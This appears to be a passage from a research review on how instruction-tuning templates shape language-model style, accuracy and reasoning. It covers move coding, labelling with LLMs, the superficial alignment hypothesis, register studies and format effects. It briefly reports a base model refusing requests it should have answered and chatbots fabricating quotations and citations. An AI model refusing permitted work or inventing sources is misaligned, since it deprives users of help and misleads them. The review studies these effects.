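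Entropy treats two sequences that differ by one optional move as entirely different. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) avoids this by using search patterns that describe a run of moves. One short pattern matched 88.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's responses and covered about half of the text in those responses. The researchers refined the patterns on the same responses they were describing, so these figures may overstate how well the pattern fits. For researchers who don't yet know which moves to look for, *QUDsim* (2025) offers a method that needs no codebook. It compares texts by the implicit questions they answer and the order of those answers.

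### Labelling with a language model

Two people can code a few hundred answers, but not a dataset the size of Alpaca. Researchers can have a language model code the rest by giving it the codebook and some worked examples. In *Can GPT-4 learn to analyze moves in research article abstracts?*, Yu, Bondi and Hyland (2024) tested this on 100 abstracts from applied linguistics journals, using the labels background, purpose, method, results and conclusion. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had an F1 score above 0.8 out of 1 on every move. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found.

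GPT-4 tended to label the first sentence of an abstract as background, even when it began with words such as "this study explores". It made this mistake 29 times with a two-example prompt and 14 times with an eight-example prompt. While the prompt was being designed, GPT-4 also treated a request to annotate an abstract "with the five rhetorical moves" as requiring all five in every abstract. These errors matter for research on templates because a model that applies a fixed pattern when labelling makes a corpus look more templated than it is.

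The same risk affects the result on introductions. Sadallah and colleagues labelled the introductions with GPT-5.5, which was much worse than human coders at recognizing claims of importance (an F1 of 0.46 against 0.70). Their finding about opening sentences depends on that label. They used the same model to label human and machine texts, but this removes the problem only if the model makes the same mistakes on both.

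| Study | Texts and labels | Labelling model | Result | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 100 abstracts, 5 moves | GPT-4 | F1 above 0.8 for every move | Judged the model's labels |
| Yu | 10 Italian CEO statements, 9 labels | GPT-4o | 84.35% correct | Judged the models' labels |
| Yu | The same 10 statements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.26% correct | Judged the models' labels |
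| Sadallah and colleagues | 32 introductions, 3 moves | GPT-5.5 | 90.1% correct (human coders: 91.1%) | Separate expert labels |
| Sadallah and colleagues | The same 32 introductions, 10 steps | GPT-5.5 | 69.4% correct (human coders: 75.2%) | Separate expert labels |

The last column affects how much the other figures mean. In the 2024 study, two assessors judged whether each of GPT-4's labels was right, and they disagreed with each other on only 12 of 678 sentences. People who see a plausible label first are likely to accept it, even when they would otherwise have chosen another. *Creating a Move Corpus of Three-Minute Thesis Presentations* (Ishii and Hirano, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.953 between ChatGPT-o1 and one rater and 0.924 between ChatGPT-o1 and the other, but only 0.905 between the two raters. This is the pattern to expect if each rater started from the machine's labels and changed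 a few different ones. The comparison by Sadallah and colleagues is stricter because the expert labels already existed and the human coders worked from scratch.

On that stricter test, GPT-5.5 recognized broad moves nearly as well as trained people but was somewhat worse at the smaller steps within them. Yu cites a similar gap in an earlier experiment by Kim and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and reached 92.3% for moves and 80.2% for steps. A codebook for machine labelling should therefore stay fairly coarse.

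Comparing labels from two models helps to find errors. In Yu's tests, labels on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed were right about 94% to 95% of the time. She suggests building corpora from these sentences alone, which suits her purpose of giving language learners clear examples. But this would be a poor way to measure a convention, because the models agreed on only 67% to 74% of sentences, mostly the explicit ones. Leaving out the rest would remove many of the unusual sentences that make a corpus varied and create gaps in the sequences of moves.

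A better approach is to send disagreements between models to people, as Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did in *Enhancing LLM-assisted move annotation* for 800 abstracts labelled by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People should also check some of the labels the models agree on, because two models can make the same mistake. Researchers at Caltech found that prompting rarely changed a model's answer when it was confidently wrong, so rewriting the prompt may not fix such mistakes. High agreement between people doesn't guarantee good machine labels either. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026), models fell short of human performance even on features that human coders reliably agreed on.

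### What researchers have coded so far

No published study appears to have coded a whole instruction-tuning corpus for moves. In the closest precedent, *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues collected refusals from public instruction-tuning and preference-training datasets. One person labelled more than 8,600 of them, and four people independently labelled about 500. The researchers then trained classifiers that can sort refusals in much larger datasets.

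Their 16 categories describe why an answer refuses, broadly separating requests that a model cannot fulfil from those it should not fulfil, but they don't describe how the refusal proceeds. Two refusals in the same category could differ completely, with one apologizing and offering an alternative and the other declining in four words. The study does show that people and classifiers can label training data on this scale. Most other work measures what finished models write. The studies of empathy and research introductions measure moves, while Reinhart (2024) measured register and found a noun-heavy style in instruction-tuned models.

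The accuracy figures for abstracts and CEO letters may not carry over to an instruction-tuning corpus. Research abstracts have a small set of well-studied moves, whereas the corpus mixes essays with code, tables and one-word answers. A researcher would have to retest the labelling model on each task type.

### Does counting moves miss the point of a genre?

If a genre is a response to a situation, as Carolyn Miller held, a list of moves records only traces of that response. The rhetoric scholars Omizo and Hart-Davidson apply this view to chatbots, arguing that machine-written text is only generic because it has the forms of a genre without a writer's position in a particular situation. They call the relation between form and audience "genre signaling" and propose to measure it by the stability, frequency and periodicity of a text's formal features. Readers may assume a text is accurate and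 trustworthy when these signals appear at the expected rates.

In *Simulated Social Action*, Banting (2025) tested the idea on literary criticism. In June 2025 she asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude to write an original scholarly essay on L. M. Montgomery's novel *Anne of Green Gables*. All three produced the discipline's usual lines of argument: praise for complexity, corrections of earlier critics, and claims that something in the novel was "not merely" one thing but another. ChatGPT and Copilot also wrote "I argue", as literary critics do.

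Much of the evidence was false. Copilot supported a claim about nature with the quotations "the trees whispered" and "the hills watched", neither of which is in the novel. Claude's first draft made a point about the novel's seasonal structure without citing anyone. After Banting asked for a review of earlier scholarship, the second draft credited an analysis of that structure to a scholar named Allison Macleod, but Banting could find no such work. A coder would have labelled these passages "quoting evidence" and "citing earlier research", the same labels that real quotations and citations would get.

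Some of these errors reflect the set-up, because Banting did not give the chatbots the novel, and Claude told her it was working without the full text. She accepts that later models may quote more accurately. She mainly argues that criticism means reading a particular book and answering particular people, and that a program recombining the language of earlier critics does neither, even if it quotes well.

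This is a strong objection to treating a list of moves as a full account of a genre, but a weaker one to using moves to study training data. In instruction tuning, an annotator's reasons for including a warning affect the model only if they leave some trace in the text of the examples. A warning that recurs in the same place in thousands of answers affects it directly. Training can therefore transmit a recurring form even when the form has lost its purpose. If every essay in a training set follows a claim with a quotation, the model gets practice in producing quotations at that point, whether or not it has a source to quote from.

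A corpus can show part of a genre's purpose through the kinds of requests each move appears with. Suppose warnings appear in 95% of answers about mixing cleaning products and 5% of answers about folding napkins. A model could learn from this corpus that warnings go with danger. If the figure were 95% for both, it could learn only that how-to answers contain warnings. The researcher should therefore also label whether each request calls for a warning, and compare how often warnings appear when they are needed and when they are not.

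## How a repeated format spreads to new requests

Coding a corpus shows how regular its answers are, but not what a model will do after training on them. The training loss allows a fairly exact prediction for requests like those in the training set, but it predicts very little about other requests, so researchers have had to study those by experiment.

### What the loss rewards

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the instruction-tuning loss for k pairs of a request x and an answer y, and a model with internal numbers, or parameters, θ, as

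L(θ) = −(1/k) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i).

The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

log p_θ(y | x) = Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

A token that the model predicts with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Facts differ between examples, but an opening such as "Sure" stays the same, so every example that has it trains the model toward that opening.

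Suppose that 90% of the example answers open with "Sure" and 10% with "Here", and that nothing in the requests shows which to expect. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of q, its average loss on the first word is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where its slope, −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), equals zero. It is 0.33 there, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.99. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for exaggerating the habit, and a well-fitted model reproduces the habit's frequency in the training data.

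The exaggeration happens when the model generates text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so every answer opens with "Sure" and the other 10% of openings disappear. Sampling from the model's probabilities would preserve the 90%. Many systems fall between the two by sampling at a lower temperature, which favors likely tokens more strongly. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises 0.90 to about 0.99.

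If the requests make the exceptions predictable, the model can lower its loss further. For example, if all the answers that open with "Here" reply to requests for code, the model can give "Sure" a probability near zero for code and near one for the other training requests. But if the training set contains no eulogies, the loss doesn't determine how the model will begin one.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

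*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" from those it learned in pretraining. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune the model.

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on their 1,000 examples and compared it with other models on 300 new requests. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Similarly, 5% of ReAlign's rewritten data produced most of its gain.

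To keep the style of the examples uniform, the researchers dropped forum answers written in the first person and changed the usual "This article…" at the start of wikiHow pages to "The following answer…". When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

A few examples could also teach the model to follow formats it had never seen. An early version did badly when users specified which parts an answer should have. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named elements, it wrote an executive summary and a different set of sections. The researchers added six examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with the headings "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use". None of the training examples was a marketing plan, but the retrained model used all five of the user's headings. The paper shows only two such answers,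 so it is unclear how reliably this worked.

One finding in *LIMA* fits less well with the idea that format is only superficial. In preliminary experiments, acknowledging the question before answering it generally improved the model's performance, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that this helped the model reason. What looks like a polite opening may therefore have changed the content of the answer.

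GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of a smaller model's answers from 1 to 6, and training that model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not raise its scores. But the grading instructions reserved a 6 for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and did not mention correctness for any grade. Scores like these could level off once a model has learned the format, even if its accuracy is still rising.

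### The critics' case

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks, and tested them on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

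P ∝ D^(1/b).

Each additional example improves performance by less than the one before. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of new maths problems correctly, and the maths copy answered 46.5% correctly. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the less accurate LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy in 0.24%. Much of the early evidence for the hypothesis consists of preference comparisons like this one.

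To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of models trained on different amounts of data. The maths examples broke each problem into smaller questions and put the final answer after a marker. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. But it doesn't establish that tuning creates new abilities, because the extra examples may have helped the model use reasoning skills it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues mention this possibility. Breaking a problem into smaller questions is also both a format and a way of solving it, so some of the improvement in reasoning may have come from learning the format more reliably.

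### A definition in bits

Part of the dispute is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches this level:

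C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a pretrained model with parameters θ, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ). This measures only the length of what somebody has to add to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changed parameters. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are very complex without the model but simple with it.

The additions can be tiny. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs improved little on that. The best very short programs were mostly prompts with a few examples.

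Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer the critics. A model may need very little added information to perform well, even if it needs a great deal to perform as well as possible, so the number of examples required depends on the chosen δ. For the smaller SmolLM3, maths performance levelled off only when programs reached about 6 gigabytes.

The definition has limits. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds, and the researchers could not estimate how complex the tasks are without a model. They also set no cutoff for a "short" program or "high" performance, so it is hard to refute the hypothesis with any single result.

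A small addition can change the content of answers as well as their style. The 545-byte program more than doubled the number of right answers. The hypothesis could therefore be true in this sense even if a template strongly affected what answers said.

"Superficial" could also refer to where in the network the changes occur. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and tuned models layer by layer and found that they differed mainly in the last layers. But these are apparently not the best layers to train. OLMo 2 7B solved 37.5% of maths problems when they trained only its middle layers, compared with 28% when they used the same method on all layers.

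### Training on one kind of task

Hewitt and colleagues tested generalization more directly by deliberately using inadequate training data. They tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on this data and compared each with the same model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A judge model chose the better answer, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

One experiment trained models on LIMA's answers alone, with the requests deleted. These models still won about 43% of comparisons, while the base models won 2.4% (Llama 2) and 4.7% (OLMo). Some LIMA answers begin by rephrasing the question, which might have taught the models how answers relate to requests, but removing most of these openings made almost no difference.

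The base models could apparently already match answers to requests. For a given request, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to a random other answer 80.4% of the time before it was trained on answers and 77.4% of the time afterward. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the training mainly made the model more likely to write text in the form of an answer.

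In another experiment, they trained on only one kind of task and then tested the models on general requests:

| Training data | Form of the training answers | Win rate, Llama 2 | Win rate, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Programming | Short pieces of Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths | Worked solution, then four hash signs and a number | 23.7% | 30.3% |
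| Poetry | Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | Ingredients with hyphens, then instructions | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | Moves of a game | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still gave an ordinary explanation when asked how the US states got their names. The maths-trained model used the GSM8K format for requests that closely resembled maths problems. Most of its other answers looked ordinary until the end, where it often added four hash signs and a number. The recipe-trained model began its answer about the states with a hyphen, like the ones in its training data's ingredient lists.

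These leftovers appeared at the beginning and end of answers, where the training examples had been most regular. Chess was the exception, because almost every answer turned into a game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, often with "1. e4". Once an answer starts that way, the only natural continuation is more chess, whereas a hyphen can begin a list about anything.

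These experiments used greedy decoding, which shows only each model's most likely answer. With random sampling, a poetry-trained model might occasionally produce a poem about state names.

The results suggest that a convention found in only one task will mostly appear in answers to similar requests, with traces at the beginning or end of other answers. A convention that recurs across many tasks should spread further, because almost any new request will resemble something in the training set. If emails, recipes and explanations all close with an offer of more help, the model is unlikely to learn that the offer is specific to any one of them.

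Hewitt and colleagues also got Llama 2 to follow instructions without any training, by adjusting its probabilities with three handwritten rules. The first made the model more likely to stop as an answer grew longer, the second discouraged repetition, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 tokens throughout the answer. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. The third rule made "I", "We" and "should" less likely, among other tokens, because the base model tended to use these words to refuse requests it should have answered. Changing the probability of a few common words can therefore affect whether the user gets an answer.

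### Measuring register across genres

A model can also carry over a register, which is harder to spot than hash signs because it shows only in how often many features occur. In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber developed a method for measuring register differences, called multidimensional analysis. He counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, pronouns and passives, in texts from 23 registers, then used factor analysis to find which features tend to rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts, so they belong to one dimension, which Biber interpreted as narrative.

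A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature frequencies:

score = Σ w_j (f_j − m_j) / s_j.

Here f_j is the frequency of feature j in the text, m_j and s_j are its mean and standard deviation in a reference corpus, and w_j is its weight on the dimension. Biber found six dimensions:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
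| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("here", "yesterday") | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Information added while speaking | Information carefully packed together |

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied this method to a corpus of contemporary British English. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the human writer's. Human writers also change style within a text, so the researchers measured each model's shift relative to the difference between the writer's opening and continuation.

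When given a text that contained no instruction, base models continued it. Tuned models had extended their habit of answering to such texts and tended to treat them as tasks, summarizing them, rating them or answering questions in them. They needed an explicit instruction to continue a text in the same style.

Even with this instruction, most models moved toward informational writing, explicit reference and less abstract language. Narrative style changed little on average. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B was the most human-like model overall, with a shift comparable to the difference between two parts of a human text. With the tuned version, some very different texts had almost the same scores on the involved and persuasive dimensions. Shifts were larger in Czech.

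The researchers also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with its text-completion mode. On the first two dimensions, the two differed mainly in fiction, including humor, mystery and romance, and were about the same in press and academic texts. Someone who used the model only for reports might miss a change that a novelist would easily notice. The completion version had also had preference training, so this isn't a clean comparison of base and tuned models.

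Temperature had no systematic effect on these scores. Always choosing the likeliest token can make every response open the same way, but it apparently doesn't explain the broader change in register. Replacing the short instruction with ChatGPT's long system prompt did shift GPT-3.5's style considerably.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, with texts ranging from academic articles to television scripts. The tuned models they tested used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "consumption") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama 3 were closer to human rates.

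Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. "Tapestry" would be unremarkable in a novel, but GPT-4o used words like it in many genres. The base models showed no comparable overuse. The smaller one overused "Deborah", but mostly because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

The Llama comparisons link the noun-heavy register to tuning. The register appears in many genres, which fits the idea that tuning teaches one register that then spreads. Comparing base and tuned models doesn't show which stage of tuning was responsible, and Reinhart and colleagues had no public documentation of the stages.

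Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that continuation studies have another weakness. The first 500 words already show the model which register to use, so the test mostly measures what it learned in pretraining. They instead described the situation and asked seven tuned models for conversations, research introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports, then measured how far each set of texts was from human writing across all 67 features at once.

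In every register, every model's texts differed from human texts by more than two samples of human texts would be expected to differ from each other. The models' ranking by closeness to human texts changed with the register, and larger models were not consistently closer. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually narrowed the gap only a little. The gap was much larger for conversation than for how-to articles, as one would expect if tuning data contains many instructions and little small talk.

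The study included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the distance comes from tuning. The prompts may also have contributed. In the story task, the researchers started the model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is typical of an assistant and unlikely in a story.

### When tuning removes a habit

Tuning can reduce the formatting in a model's writing, although people often blame it for the headings, bullet points and bold text in chatbot answers. Models produce this formatting with Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols common on programming sites and forums. In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 Markdown features across ten essays, and the tuned version produced 5. Em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words to zero.

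Other companies' tuned models behaved differently. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.23 in a small sample of published essays. When told to write plain prose without Markdown, it dropped the headings and bullets but still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 to 0.19 under the same instruction.

Freeburg argues that em dashes are a remnant of Markdown, which models learn in pretraining and which tuning then amplifies or suppresses. This explanation is hard to test because it can account for either a high or a low count. OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1's base version, so nobody outside the company can check whether tuning increased its use of em dashes. The Llama comparison is small, and em dashes fell from only four in the base model's essays. The drop in Markdown is clearer, and it is a reason to check the base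 model before attributing a tuned model's bullet points to the example answers it was tuned on.

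## Effects on accuracy, reasoning and range of content

A model can drop its bullet points or em dashes and still make the same claims. To test whether a template also changes the claims, researchers have mostly used maths problems, whose answers they can check. The ReAlign project rewrote existing answers to fit set formats and found a large effect on maths, but its experiments can't show that the format alone was responsible.

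### ReAlign's maths results

According to *Reformatted Alignment*, LLaMA-2-13B solved 46.77% of new GSM8K problems after training on the original answers and 56.63% after training on the rewritten ones. Both scores are low by current standards. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), four later models each solved at least 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems.

The rewritten answers were two and a half times as long as the originals, so the gain might have come from the extra text. To check this, the ReAlign researchers also had GPT-3.5 add step-by-step explanations without the template. The table shows accuracy on new problems from the same dataset.

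| Training answers | Average length (tokens) | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| GSM8K, with explanations | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| GSM8K, in the template | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| MATH, original | 244 | 6.14% | 13.18% |
| MATH, with explanations | 294 | 7.30% | 13.94% |
| MATH, in the template | 375 | 7.14% | 15.30% |

Mistral's GSM8K figures are uncertain because the paper's main results table lists different ones, 57.62% for the original answers and 62.47% for the template. The template raised accuracy by 4.85 points in that table and by 6.91 points in the other.

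Length doesn't explain the gain on GSM8K, since explanations of similar length helped LLaMA-2 only slightly and made Mistral worse. On MATH, however, LLaMA-2 did about as well with the explanations as with the template.

The researchers conclude that a well-organized format helps more than explanations do. But GPT-3.5 wrote the template's opening analysis whenever the original answer lacked one, so the training sets may differ in their reasoning as well as their layout.

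The researchers also tried two variants of the template on GSM8K, one that separated words from calculations and one that put double angle brackets around each calculation. Mistral scored lower with both (62.09% and 63.61%) than with the standard template (68.16%). The researchers attribute this to the standard template being closer to how people write. But LLaMA-2 scored slightly higher with the brackets (57.01% against 56.63%), so this explanation fits only one of the two models.

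In another experiment, the scoring may have favored the template. When the training answers followed the template, models trained on MATH scored higher on GSM8K, rising from 14.48% to 25.17% (LLaMA-2) and from 28.35% to 38.21% (Mistral). The researchers took the last number in each answer as the model's result, and the template ends with the result and a conclusion. A model that had learned this ending could score higher even if its calculations were no better. Learning the ending can't explain the gain from training on GSM8K, whose original answers already end with the final number.

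### Reasoning in a required format

Experiments with prompts avoid the question of what GPT-3.5 added, because the model stays the same and only the requested format changes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked ten models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, which are notations for data or documents. They define the format tax as

format tax = score in free form − score in the required format.

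The tax was positive on average for the six models with downloadable weights. It would have been zero if format affected only presentation. Across 144 combinations of model, reasoning test, format and decoding method, Lee and colleagues found 72 statistically significant losses and four significant gains.

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, which was most of the loss. Some systems also block every token that would break the format, and this accounted for 1.6 points.

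Format requirements also affected writing quality. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% for writing quality in free form and 6.8 points less when it had to write in LaTeX. The markup might have lowered the judge model's scores, so the researchers removed it and had the judge score only the prose. The loss was then 7.8 points, so the prose had become worse. When the model wrote freely and converted its text to LaTeX afterward, it lost less than a point. This is good evidence that a formatting requirement can change the content.

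Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, had no average loss when the prompt merely asked for a format. Fan got a very different result for Haiku using only the hardest level of competition maths problems and a long, detailed JSON format. The format required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach, give steps with checks, and state the answer. Fan also wrote a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose:

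| Model | Free reasoning | Required parts in prose | Required parts in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose prompt is a template in the sense used here because it prescribes moves but not a notation. It lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by nearly 9. Fan attributes these drops to the longer prompt, but the required moves could also be responsible. Requiring JSON then lowered both scores by much more.

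Fan proposes that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, so a model with enough capacity for both loses no accuracy. Results on the easy GSM8K problems fit this explanation, because JSON changed no model's accuracy there by more than 4 points. But Fan measures capability by accuracy with free reasoning, and Sonnet and Haiku were almost equal on that measure, so it could not have predicted that Haiku would lose accuracy and Sonnet would not. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its JSON answers reached the output limit before they were complete. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted even when the limit was four times as high.

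Evidence that output formats harm the strongest models is limited. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133. Fan also cites a 2026 causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues, which found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Formats probably do little harm in most ordinary uses, but more when the problem is hard for the model or the format requires a lot of extra text.

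Both research groups found that reasoning first and formatting afterward recovered most of the lost accuracy. In Fan's test, GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4% when it reasoned and formatted at the same time, 56.7% when it formatted its solution at the end, and 59.6% with no format at all. This suggests that the order of moves in a training template matters more than their number. A template that opened with the result would make the model answer before it had reasoned.

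### Structure and content in reasoning traces

Since 2024, many models have written a long reasoning trace before their answer, in which they try approaches, check results and go back to correct mistakes. Developers often train smaller models on these traces. The traces have their own conventions, so researchers can change form and content separately to see which one the smaller model needs.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, examined 17,000 successful traces and found four stages that correspond closely to moves: framing the problem, exploring solutions, verifying them, and combining the results. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" often marked a shift between stages. Lippmann and Yang then had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write traces using these stages and phrases as a template, and compared them as training data with about 18,000 traces from the reasoning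 model DeepSeek R1.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o traces with wrong final answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o traces | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

These are scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The imitation traces worked nearly as well as the real ones for the two smaller models, and even traces that led to wrong answers were better than no traces. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, since the wrong-answer traces still contain correct reasoning up to the answer. The comparison also lacks ordinary step-by-step solutions by GPT-4o, so it is impossible to tell how much the four stages added to the benefit of seeing any worked solution.

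Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, a different team from the one behind SCAR, damaged traces on purpose. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces and averaged the scores on four maths tests:

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and intact | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
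| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

The table supports a more limited claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that structure matters and the content of individual steps matters little. Models tolerated many wrong numbers but performed very badly when trained on nothing but random digits. Shuffling the steps also changes more than the form, because a step that relies on an earlier result makes no sense before it. The models apparently needed a sequence in which each step follows from the last, which depends partly on content.

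Words associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait", did little to improve accuracy on their own. After training on examples with two-thirds of the reasoning steps deleted, the model used such words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

In some experiments, the content of the trace mattered even less. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) reports training models from scratch on a formal solver's traces and solutions. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Position* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama and Qwen models on question answering, where incorrect traces followed by correct answers made better training data than correct traces did. In both cases, the models still had correct solutions to learn from. Replacing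 every digit may have made the solutions wrong too, which could explain the collapse Li and colleagues saw.

A smaller model can also copy the form of a reasoning trace without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compares 14 models and reports that the original reasoning models' effort rose with how difficult people find a problem (a correlation of 0.64). Models trained on their traces copied the traces' length but not this relation.

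### Reasoning in another model's style

Conventions learned from ordinary chat answers can also affect performance at maths. For the LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers trained several models on another model's answers to the Alpaca requests. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is another name for instruction tuning.) The models mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a test of following instructions, but some became much worse at competition maths. Removing the few maths problems from the training data made no difference.

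Qwen models got worse even when trained on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitating a weaker teacher can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think the training pushed each model into a style of reasoning that it was bad at using. For example, Qwen normally sets out its maths in LaTeX and Markdown, but it stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model that rarely used them.

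A small amount of further training on unrelated chat answers that Qwen had written earlier restored most of its maths score. Starting its solutions with some of its original text also helped. So little unrelated text should not have restored the ability if the earlier training had destroyed it. The knowledge was apparently still there, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but the new style made it harder to use.

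A change of vocabulary alone doesn't seem to cause this. The researchers also had models answer in the style of a pirate and then trained them on their own pirate answers. This did little or no harm, except on the instruction-following test, which penalizes some features of pirate speech. The pirate answers sounded strange, but they followed each model's own way of working through a request.

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared solutions polished by a stronger model with solutions that stayed close to a small model's own style. The polished solutions got a higher quality score (1.70 against 1.37), but training the small model on them led to lower accuracy (34.06% against 39.12%). The polishing also repaired and reorganized the reasoning, so style was not the only difference. Still, developers who choose solutions by quality score may end up with worse training data.

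These results seem to conflict with SCAR, where training on GPT-3.5's consistent answers worked better than training on human ones. One likely reason is that SCAR's experiments included base models such as OLMo-7B, which had no trained style of reasoning to lose. SCAR also compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of many people, not with the trained model's own.

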